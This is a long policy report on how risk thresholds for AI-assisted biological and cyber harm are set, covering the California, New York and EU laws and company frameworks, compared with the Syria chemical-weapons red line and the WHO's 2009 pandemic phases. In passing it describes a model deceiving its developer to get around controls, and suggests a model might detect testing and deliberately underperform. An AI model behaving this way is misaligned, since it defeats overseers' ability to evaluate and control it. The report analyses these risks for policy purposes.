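A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if either results in death or injury. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that counts without harm. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

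If thieves copied the weights of a biology-capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt. None of Anthropic's five biology cases appears reportable, because nobody has linked them to any injury. The Indian toxin plot would not have been reportable either, whatever ChatGPT contributed, because police arrested the men before they harmed anyone.

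SB 53 also requires developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a plain reading, this applies only if the risk comes from a critical safety incident as the law defines it. A developer that discovered a user planning an attack would probably have no duty to report it under this provision.

Legislators amended the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis, of the July 2025 version, put the harm threshold at over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final statute doesn't explain why the legislature chose 50 people.

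There is a reasonable case for a narrow duty, because if companies had to report every alarming conversation, the office would receive too many questions from students and novelists. The duty could still cover stolen weights without this problem, since such thefts should be rare and fairly easy to define. The authorities would also have the best chance of limiting the damage in the first few days after a theft.

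New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of incident. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to have a "reasonable belief" that it has.

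New York's lower confirmation standard may matter more than its shorter deadline. Suppose police find chatbot logs on an attacker's laptop, and specialists take six weeks to establish that the model gave expert-level help. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the specialists finished, while in New York the logs alone might be enough to start the reporting period.

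New York nearly adopted a trigger that did not require harm to have occurred. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act replaced this ban with duties to publish and report. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the new office can make regulations that add reporting requirements.

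Neither state will tell the public much about individual incidents. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and each state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. An analyst could learn from these summaries that an incident occurred, but probably not what the AI contributed.

### The European Union's earlier trigger

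Koessler and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American limit, as posing *systemic risk*. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one person's death or serious harm to one person's health; the Act has no equivalent of the 50-person figure. Serious harm to property or the environment also counts, as do some disruptions of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights.

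A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess four risks, one of which is CBRN attacks and accidents, including the risk from models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors. As in California, the companies define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

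| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | None; one death is enough for a report |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (10 for a death) |
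| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws differ most in what a regulator can do before harm occurs. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself and fining the developer. It can order a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by warning that a model poses a concrete risk.

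A bad result in a laboratory trial could therefore lead to action in Europe before anyone was harmed. But the Act does not specify how bad the result must be, so the Commission would have to defend its judgment case by case. The Commission can also withdraw a model, but this would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Federal policy in the United States relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities, including those related to biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an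 independent outside auditor then check that the controls work, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Companies still set their own thresholds, so an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as intended even if its thresholds were far too high. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

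The government had also arranged a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models in August, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing the rules. If those rules contain triggers, outsiders cannot check whether a model has met one.

Three proposals in Congress would go much further by letting the government block a dangerous model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Officials could then act on a capability before it caused harm. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest trigger, because developers would need approval before releasing any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards,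 which could leave developers unsure what would get a model blocked. None had become law by early December.

### Campaigns for international red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The 2025 Athens Roundtable, part of an annual series on AI and the rule of law, also discussed which AI risks are unacceptable. With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

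Helping people build weapons of mass destruction is an obvious candidate for a red line, since hardly any government would defend it in public. But "helping" has the same problem as Anthropic's old threshold for novel weapons, which, read literally, many models already met. Agreeing on a prohibition also doesn't provide a way to detect violations. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a secret weapons program through Biopreparat, and the convention still has no inspection body. An agreement on AI would need a test that governments accept and someone with access to the models to run it.

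### From a harm figure to a capability test

SB 53's figure of 50 casualties specifies how severe a harm must be, but not how probable. A "foreseeable and material" risk could mean a chance of one in ten or one in 10,000. Until someone chooses a probability, no test result can show that a model exceeds the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues describe how a regulator could turn a complete risk threshold into a test. The regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, and analysts model the routes by which AI could lead to harm. The analysts use this risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back within the limit. Companies then test for that capability. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in a similar way to determine which safety measures are adequate.

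Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. It also lets the company replace its safeguards with better ones, provided the risk stays below the limit. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and biological risk estimates depend so heavily on judgment that outsiders would struggle to prove one was too low.

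Choosing the limit is also a political decision, because it requires weighing AI's harms against its benefits and deciding how much safeguards may cost and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these choices, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave them to the companies.

### Expected harm and the way a model is released

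*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, tries to turn the companies' different thresholds into a common minimum that outsiders could audit. For misuse, it starts from this formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Analysts do the calculation for each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. They then adjust for how the developer releases the model. The adjustment factor is 1 for access through a public online service and less than 1 for tighter access. It can be more than 1 for open weights because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

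For example, suppose that without AI there are 20 attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and that a success causes 1,000 casualties. The expected harm is two casualties a year. If a publicly available model doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, expected harm rises to 12 casualties a year, ten of them due to AI. If limiting access to vetted users cut that added harm to a tenth, AI would add one casualty a year. If releasing the weights tripled it, AI would add 30. A regulator with a limit of five added casualties a year could allow the model for vetted users but not for the public, even though its test scores would be the same. Regulators therefore can't convert a legal harm limit into a single pass mark for every release.

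Anterola and colleagues calculated how much harm an AI model could add through cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To reduce this to $1 billion, the amount in SB 53, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

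This does not show that such a model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The statute's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, whereas nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common attacks that each do comparatively little damage. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, and it also acknowledges that its release multipliers are the researchers' own assumptions.

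Its proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks therefore doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would cross it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

The rule requires the lower end of a statistical interval around the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter. It doesn't prevent this, because with the type of interval the paper specifies, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. Requiring it to exceed 5% would take three successes in ten, but then someone would have to justify the 5%, which is what Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid.

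### Why biology has no defensible number

The same method produced no number for biological weapons. Analysts of cyberattacks can check all three parts of the formula against records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for analysts to check any of them.

This uncertainty also affects the threshold used in any test. Suppose a regulator accepts a one in 10,000 chance per year that AI causes an attack with more than 50 casualties. If ten groups attempt such an attack each year, AI can add at most about one in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. The limit is ten times higher if one group tries and ten times lower if 100 do. The acceptable uplift therefore varies a hundredfold depending on how many groups the regulator assumes will try.

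Anterola and colleagues also looked for a biological test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network. They found none that was hard enough to distinguish between the best models, validated by outsiders, and broad enough to cover the whole chain from planning to release. The VCT is still hard enough but covers only part of the chain, and models already score close to the maximum on written questions about planning an attack. None of the tests they considered specifically measures the delivery stage.

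Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole chain, but other researchers cannot repeat them. In one series, uplift rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just below a preset threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Without margins of error, nobody can tell whether these changes are real. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

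Expert judgment could fill some of the gaps, but Anterola and colleagues know of no published exercise detailed enough. Such an exercise would have to estimate the probability of success at every stage, compare the results with an explicit baseline without AI, and use a method that several companies accept. For example, RAND's earlier study of attack plans had a baseline group, but its graders assessed whole plans rather than individual stages.

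The paper therefore describes a possible future threshold. Experts would give ranges for the uplift at each stage, and a computer would combine them in many simulated scenarios. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, an attacker's chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the results, with the gains concentrated in the stages that now hold attackers back. Only about one scenario in ten would need to show a doubling. The rule is precautionary, much like Anthropic's decision to act when it could not rule out danger.

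But regulators would still need a baseline to know how much a doubling matters. A threshold based only on a ratio would treat an increase from one in a million to two in a million the same as an increase from one in 100 to two in 100, although the second adds 10,000 times as much risk per attempt. The paper began with expected harm because it allows such comparisons, and a ratio alone does not.

The proposed threshold is also aimed at much larger disasters than the law is. Anterola and colleagues based it on the companies' thresholds, which concern mass-casualty attacks and, in some cases, damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model that helped someone injure 60 people could stay below the proposed threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

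Even if researchers agreed on a threshold, California could penalise a company for exceeding it only if the company had put it in its own framework. Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold could become enforceable through the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53. The EU route looks quicker, because the Commission can already evaluate models and impose fines. The Commission would still need the missing estimates to defend a particular threshold if a developer challenged it in court.

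## Syria's chemical weapons red line and the WHO pandemic phases

Governments and international bodies have set triggers in advance for other dangers, and in two well-documented cases the trigger event happened. In 2012 the US president declared a red line on chemical weapons in Syria. The Syrian government crossed it, and many people thought the American response was too weak. In 2009 an influenza outbreak reached the top phase of an alert scale that the World Health Organization (WHO) had defined by geographic spread, and many people thought the response was out of proportion to the disease.

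### The wording of August 2012

On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Obama about possibly using American forces in Syria, then in its second year of civil war. Obama replied that he had not ordered any military engagement, but that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" start "moving around or being utilized" would be a red line and would change his calculus. He also warned of enormous consequences. ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) points out that news outlets soon simplified this into a ban on using chemical weapons, and that Obama had not made the consequences clear. PolitiFact (2013) thought the context made them clear, since the question was about force and the line therefore marked where the United States might use it.

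The wording caused problems almost immediately. It was unclear how many weapons made "a whole bunch", or whether a single shell would count. The other condition, weapons "moving around", was arguably met within six weeks, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said Syria had moved some of its weapons to secure them better. The move was closer to good news than to a provocation, and the US government didn't treat it as crossing the line.

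By April 2013 the White House was describing the red line as any use of chemical weapons, or their transfer to terrorist groups. This was clearer because it left out harmless movements of the weapons and no longer depended on quantity. But the administration adopted it just as evidence of small-scale use was coming in, which committed it to a stricter line than it seemed ready to enforce.

### "Varying degrees of confidence"

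The first reports concerned an alleged attack in Homs in December 2012 and others in Aleppo and Damascus in March 2013. On 24 April, eight senators asked Obama whether the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. The White House answered the next day that the intelligence agencies believed "with varying degrees of confidence" that the government had used them on a small scale. The evidence included samples from people exposed to a nerve agent. The chain of custody for these samples was unclear, so the agencies could not confirm how the exposure had happened.

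The phrase leaves out the most important information, whether most of the agencies were nearly sure or mostly guessing. Congress had tried to stop this kind of vagueness after the 2002 Iraq estimate. With Iraq in mind, a White House official told reporters on 25 April 2013 that, given recent US experience, "intelligence assessments are not alone sufficient". The evidence would have to be "airtight" before Obama decided anything.

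The caution was reasonable, but nobody had mentioned such a standard in August 2012. The administration announced it only after it had evidence that the trigger had been met, which made the standard look like an excuse, whatever the motive. Senator John McCain, who wanted the United States to intervene, complained that the letter gave the president "an out", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *White House all but sure Syria used chemical weapons*.

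A reporter on the call asked whether anyone could ever meet the standard in a country as chaotic as Syria. The official replied that the simplest way was for United Nations investigators to get access. The Syrian government controlled that access and had strong reasons to refuse it. When confirmation depends on the suspect's cooperation, the suspect can prevent the trigger from being met.

### The June finding

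The United States confirmed the use of chemical weapons without UN access, though it took another seven weeks. On 13 June, Ben Rhodes (2013), a deputy national security adviser, said the agencies now had high confidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times in the past year. They estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, fewer than two in every thousand of the war's 90,000 dead.

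Laboratory results alone could not have settled the matter because, as Rhodes explained, a positive sample shows that someone was exposed to a nerve agent, but not where, how or by whom. The agencies also had reports of Syrian officials planning and carrying out attacks, and descriptions of when and how the attacks took place. They had no reliable reports that the opposition possessed chemical weapons.

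The red line had therefore been officially crossed two months before the attack most people now associate with it. Rhodes said Obama's calculus had changed and promised the opposition more help, including direct support for its military council, but he did not specify what that support would be. Senator Dianne Feinstein had warned in April that, without action, the Syrian government would conclude that limited use carried no penalty. Nobody outside that government knows what it concluded, but a vague promise of aid to rebels it was already fighting can't have looked like the "enormous consequences" Obama had threatened.

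### Ghouta and the strike that never came

On 21 August 2013, Syrian forces fired rockets carrying a nerve agent into Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. On 30 August, Obama told reporters that well over 1,000 people had been killed, including hundreds of children, and that there was high confidence Syrian forces were responsible. British intelligence had estimated at least 350 deaths. The difference would have mattered if anyone had tied the red line to a number of deaths, but the attack was plainly large-scale by either count.

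The main difficulty was now the response rather than proof. The American assessment took nine days. UN inspectors had finally reached Damascus three days before the attack, and on 16 September they confirmed the use of a nerve agent, although their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. On 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part in a strike. Two days later, Obama announced he had decided the United States should strike but would first ask Congress to authorize it. He had not sought that authority in the year since he drew the line, and it was soon doubtful that Congress would grant it. On 4 September he told reporters that he "didn't set" a red line and that the world had.

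On 9 September, Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan five days later, and Congress never held a full vote on the strike. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

### Two readings of the outcome

Obama argued in his *Weekly Address* of 14 September 2013 that the credible threat of force had helped create the diplomatic opening. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* likewise attributes Syria's decision to Russian and American pressure and its wish to avoid airstrikes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reports in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that contractors and host countries have since destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. Inspectors also verified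 the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. A limited strike could not have achieved this, and bombing the depots might have released the chemicals.

Critics reply that the United States showed it would not carry out an explicit threat. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, leave open whether American policy after Ghouta was wise but judge that its execution was "bungled" and needlessly harmed relations with France. The French had prepared to join the strike and learned at the last moment that it was off.

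Broader damage to American credibility is harder to demonstrate. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, President Johnson escalated in Vietnam partly to reassure allies, but the British and French leaders he hoped to reassure were privately urging him not to. The commentary still states that presidents should not draw lines they are unwilling to enforce.

Later attacks count against the more optimistic reading. Obama had predicted in his televised address of 10 September, excerpted in Daily Alert's *President Obama Addresses the American People on Syria* (2013), that if the United States failed to act, the Syrian government would see no reason to stop using chemical weapons. Attacks with chlorine began within months of the agreement. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so removing the declared stockpile could not remove the means for such attacks. In April 2017, a nerve agent attack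 in the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. This time the United States responded with force, firing 59 cruise missiles at an airbase. A year later, Syrian forces killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma, and the United States struck again, joined by Britain and France.

The 2017 strike weakens the case that carrying out the threat in 2013 would have ended the attacks. It came within three days of the chemical attack that prompted it, and the reason for it was clear, but another lethal attack still followed. A larger strike in 2013 might have worked better, though the later record only modestly supports this.

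Syria had also hidden part of its programme. The OPCW reports that inspectors have raised 26 issues with the original declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. Some of the unresolved issues involve potentially large quantities of undeclared weapons. The government that took power in December 2024 has cooperated more, and in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified in Syria since 2014. In November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, cited "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

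The two readings partly answer different questions. As a deterrent, the red line had failed by June 2013 at the latest, and it failed again in August. As a bargaining threat, it brought about the removal of a large stockpile, a goal nobody had announced in 2012. Syria did not disarm completely, and chemical attacks continued to kill Syrians.

### What makes a declared line hold

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one state tries to seize gains and its opponent sets red lines to deter it. The first state therefore has a reason to look for gains that the red lines don't clearly cover. Syria's small chemical attacks fit this description well, whether or not commanders planned them that way, because they left doubt about how much agent was used and whether its use could be proved.

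Altman and Miller apply the idea to countries seeking nuclear weapons. A government that wants to stop such a country could draw its line at enriching uranium, assembling a weapon or conducting a nuclear test, and each choice has weaknesses that the other country can exploit. A nuclear test is easy to detect, but a country that has carried one out already has a working device. Assembling a weapon is an earlier sign, but a country can do it in a building that no inspector has seen. The line that is clearest and easiest to verify may therefore take effect too late.

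A clear line can also seem to permit everything short of it. A May 2013 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the war had already killed about as many people as died immediately at Nagasaki, nearly all of them by conventional means, and questioned whether the method of attack mattered more than the result. A March 2018 commentary from Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, defended singling out chemical weapons because they do not distinguish fighters from civilians, but acknowledged doubts about the value of red lines. President Macron had drawn two for Syria in 2017, and a French commentator complained that the one on chemical weapons had become "invisible". The one on humanitarian access had not brought aid into Ghouta.

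There are still good reasons to draw the line at chemical weapons, because almost every government has accepted the ban and any confirmed use breaks it, so nobody has to argue about a number. A line at 50,000 deaths from all causes would have been vaguer in practice, because the count was always disputed and no particular attack would have crossed it.

Wording a red line well is easier than ensuring that the government that declared it will respond. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, note that an adversary can ignore a red line, and the government must then follow through or back down. They don't conclude that governments should give up red lines. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article on international law, argues that legal rules complicate drawing such lines and limit the available responses. A country may generally use force only in self-defence or with the approval of the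 UN Security Council, where Russia could veto any action against Syria. Obama therefore faced legal objections abroad, as well as a reluctant Congress at home, and he could have foreseen both in 2012.

A later trigger in the same dispute carried a much milder penalty. In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights and privileges. The condition was specific, the OPCW could check it, and the members could impose the penalty by a vote. But Syria still had not complied when its government fell more than three years later. A threatened response is more credible when whoever sets the red line is willing to carry it out, but such a response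 may be too mild to change anyone's behaviour.

### The WHO's phases and the 2009 pandemic

The WHO's pandemic phases had a clearer criterion than Obama's red line, and there was no adversary to exploit the wording. The WHO, the UN's health agency, first published the scale in 1999 to help countries prepare for a new strain of influenza. It revised the scale in the spring of 2009, just as a new H1N1 strain, often called swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. The upper phases depended on where the virus was spreading from person to person.

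| Phase | Criterion | Date the WHO declared it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one country | 27 April 2009 |
| 5 | Such outbreaks in two or more countries in one WHO region | 29 April 2009 |
| 6 | Such outbreaks in at least one country in another region as well | 11 June 2009 |

None of the criteria concerned how ill people became. When the WHO declared phase 6, countries had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases and 144 deaths. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, said in her announcement that most patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

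Chan moved from phase 4 to phase 5 in two days but took six weeks to move from phase 5 to phase 6. In May, several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, urged the WHO to take severity into account before going further. By early June, the virus was spreading in Britain, Japan, Chile and Australia, and the remaining question was whether the outbreaks there were "sustained" and "community-level". Governments cared about these definitions mainly because of what phase 6 would set off. In Syria too, the argument over proof became intense only once confirming that the red line had been crossed seemed to require a strike. In both cases, the burden of the response gave people a reason to dispute whether the trigger had been met.

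Some European governments had signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when the WHO declared phase 6, and many national plans tied other measures to the phases. Britain arranged to buy up to 132 million doses, enough to vaccinate everyone twice. France ordered 94 million and cancelled 50 million in January 2010, after fewer than one in ten people had come forward for vaccination. Only one of Britain's two contracts had a break clause, which made it harder to cut the order once the disease proved milder than the plans had assumed.

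Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide by the time the WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010. The true number was much higher, since most people who die of influenza are never tested. In 2012, Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). This is similar to the 250,000 to 500,000 deaths that the WHO then attributed to seasonal influenza each year, but about 80% of those killed by the pandemic virus were under 65. The pandemic was far less severe than the one governments had planned for.

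### The criticism and the independent review

In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The same month, the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that vaccine and drug manufacturers had paid some of the experts who helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance. Critics noticed that a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until the agency removed the phrase in May 2009. It looked to them as if the WHO had changed the definition so that it could declare a pandemic.

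The WHO asked an independent committee of experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, to examine its performance. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on the decisions. The phrase about enormous numbers of deaths had never been part of the formal phase definitions, but the committee criticised the WHO for responding poorly to the confusion. It also criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic, which fed suspicions about their interests. It found the phases needlessly complex and thought the WHO should have assessed severity separately and consistently. Its warning that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic got less attention than the accusations.

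The WHO had a good reason to leave severity out of the trigger. Early in an outbreak, doctors mostly test people who are already very ill. Suppose a country has 100 deaths among 2,000 confirmed cases, which suggests the disease kills 5% of those infected. If another 198,000 people had mild infections and never saw a doctor, the true figure is 0.05%. Finding the true figure can take months, and producing a vaccine also takes months. A government that had waited for reliable figures on severity in 2009 would have ordered vaccine too late to use much of it. Even with early orders, most American doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

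Geographic spread was therefore a sensible trigger for ordering some vaccine, but a poor guide to how much to buy or whether to disrupt daily life. The mistake was to tie so many responses to a single measurement that was relevant to only some of them. A contract that let buyers order early and reduce the order later would have allowed for the missing information.

### The 2013 revision

In June 2013, the WHO replaced its six numbered phases with four named ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These describe the WHO's view of the global situation. Under the new guidance, each country assesses its own risk and chooses its measures accordingly, so declaring a pandemic no longer implies a particular national response. The WHO also gave more weight to severity in its assessments.

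This suits a disease that may be spreading widely in one country and absent from another. It also lets the WHO describe the spread of a virus accurately with less worry about triggering contracts. But a country without its own plan no longer has a global signal for when to act. Countries have to choose their own triggers, such as the sustained human transmission that Panjabi's team had agreed to watch for in 2023. A health ministry could, for instance, place a first vaccine order when the WHO declares a pandemic, then wait for hospital admission figures before deciding on the rest of the order and on school closures.

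## Arguments for and against fixing thresholds in advance

How well a trigger works depends on the event, who has to confirm it, and what they have promised to do about it. The table compares ten triggers on these points.

| Observable event | Who confirms it | Can anyone date it? | Action attached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team on a virology test | Test developers | Yes, when a model takes the test | Forecasters raise their estimate | Met about five years early; a later panel's median was no higher |
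| Novices do much better in the laboratory with AI | Researchers running a trial | Yes, but months after the models come out | None fixed | No significant effect in the largest trial; estimates fell slightly |
| A model reaches a company's biological threshold | The company | Yes, around release | Stronger safeguards | Two companies acted in 2025 because they could not rule it out |
| A confirmed AI-assisted attempt | No agreed body | The arrest, yes; AI's contribution, much later | None agreed | Several suspicious cases, none confirmed |
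| Open release of a biology-capable model | Outside evaluators | The release, yes; the capability, often later | None binding | Weaker definitions met, with no set response |
| AI can generate a working virus | No agency assigned | Yes, on publication | Government assesses the weapons risk | Arguably met in 2025; no public assessment |
| An AI incident covered by state law | The developer | Yes, usually after the harm | Report to the state | First public summaries due in 2027 |
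| Bird flu spreads steadily between people | Health officials | Roughly, after some weeks | Alert the president | Not met in 2023; officials kept watching |
| Syria uses chemical weapons | US intelligence agencies | The attack, yes; proof took days to months | Unspecified "enormous consequences" | Met in 2013; promised aid, then a disarmament deal |
| Pandemic flu takes hold in a second region | The WHO | Yes | Vaccine contracts and national plans | Met in 2009; too much vaccine for a mostly mild disease |

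The company safeguards and the bird-flu check ran most smoothly. In both cases, the people who set the trigger could check it themselves and take the action without asking permission. Where nobody had attached an action to the trigger or assigned an agency, little happened even when the event had arguably occurred. Counting outcomes across ten hand-picked cases can't settle the argument, but the cases are useful for checking claims about what thresholds do.

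### What deciding beforehand gains

Fixing thresholds in advance saves time mainly because preparations can start early. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it credited the earlier versions with pushing it to develop the filters that ASL-3 required. It had them ready in May 2025, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4 might need them. This is a company's account of its own policy, and it might have built the filters anyway for fear of bad publicity. But filters take months to build, so a company that began arguing about safeguards only after seeing the test results would have had to delay the model or release it unprotected.

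A written threshold makes later changes to the standard visible, though it can't prevent them. No earlier standard existed to compare with the White House's demand for "airtight" evidence about Syria. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, however, critics could compare the old text with the new.

Other people can also plan around a published threshold. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer points out that it gives test designers a definite question to answer, namely whether a model is close to the threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that a common minimum would reduce the pressure on careful companies to match laxer rivals. So far this benefit is mostly potential. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published a single authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepts. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on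 thresholds for advanced AI systems*, thought it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

Thresholds can restrain overreaction, as the bird-flu check did, as well as prevent neglect, which is the usual argument for them. In the 2009 pandemic, however, the threshold itself set off an excessive response. The size of the action tied to the threshold explains much of the difference. Briefing the president wastes little if the alarm is false, whereas a contract for 132 million doses of vaccine is expensive.

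### Measuring the wrong thing

A threshold that anyone can check may not track the danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, but thresholds for biological risk have the same problem. The virology test was concrete but poorly predicted novices' success in the laboratory. A threshold of "significant help" with novel weapons was closer to the real worry, but many models already fitted that description.

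A numerical threshold can still be hard to apply. Stelling and colleagues found one of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, quite precise, but noted that the company had not explained how it would measure the speedup.

The best answer is a graded trigger, in which stronger evidence is required for more expensive responses. The result of a cheap test can justify running a better test without justifying a halt to a release. Under this approach, a model that matched the virologists would have prompted laboratory trials and temporary filters, and only a clear laboratory result would have prompted anything more expensive. The 2009 pandemic supports grading, because a single measure of geographic spread set off responses that should have depended on severity. However, the independent reviewers found the WHO's six phases needlessly complex, so two or three grades are probably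 enough.

### "Good, not perfect" thresholds

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, accept that any threshold set now will be partly wrong. They advise companies and governments to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Evidence about AI catastrophes is scarce, and they prefer a rough threshold that errs on the side of safety to a precise one set after the harm has occurred.

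They therefore leave a margin by placing the line at a "substantial" increase in risk, which is more than a merely detectable increase but less than a severe one. For CBRN weapons, a model crosses the line if it raises the chance of success at any stage of an attack, or the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. If testers use expert performance as the comparison instead, a model crosses the line if it brings non-experts halfway to expert level and the gain is at least ten points. Smaller gains call for further investigation, and even crossing the line may call for stronger risk management instead of a halt.

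The 25-point rule gives a sensible result for Anthropic's planning trial. Average scores rose by 38 points with Opus 4 and by 17 with Sonnet 4, so only Opus 4 exceeds the threshold, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards only to that model.

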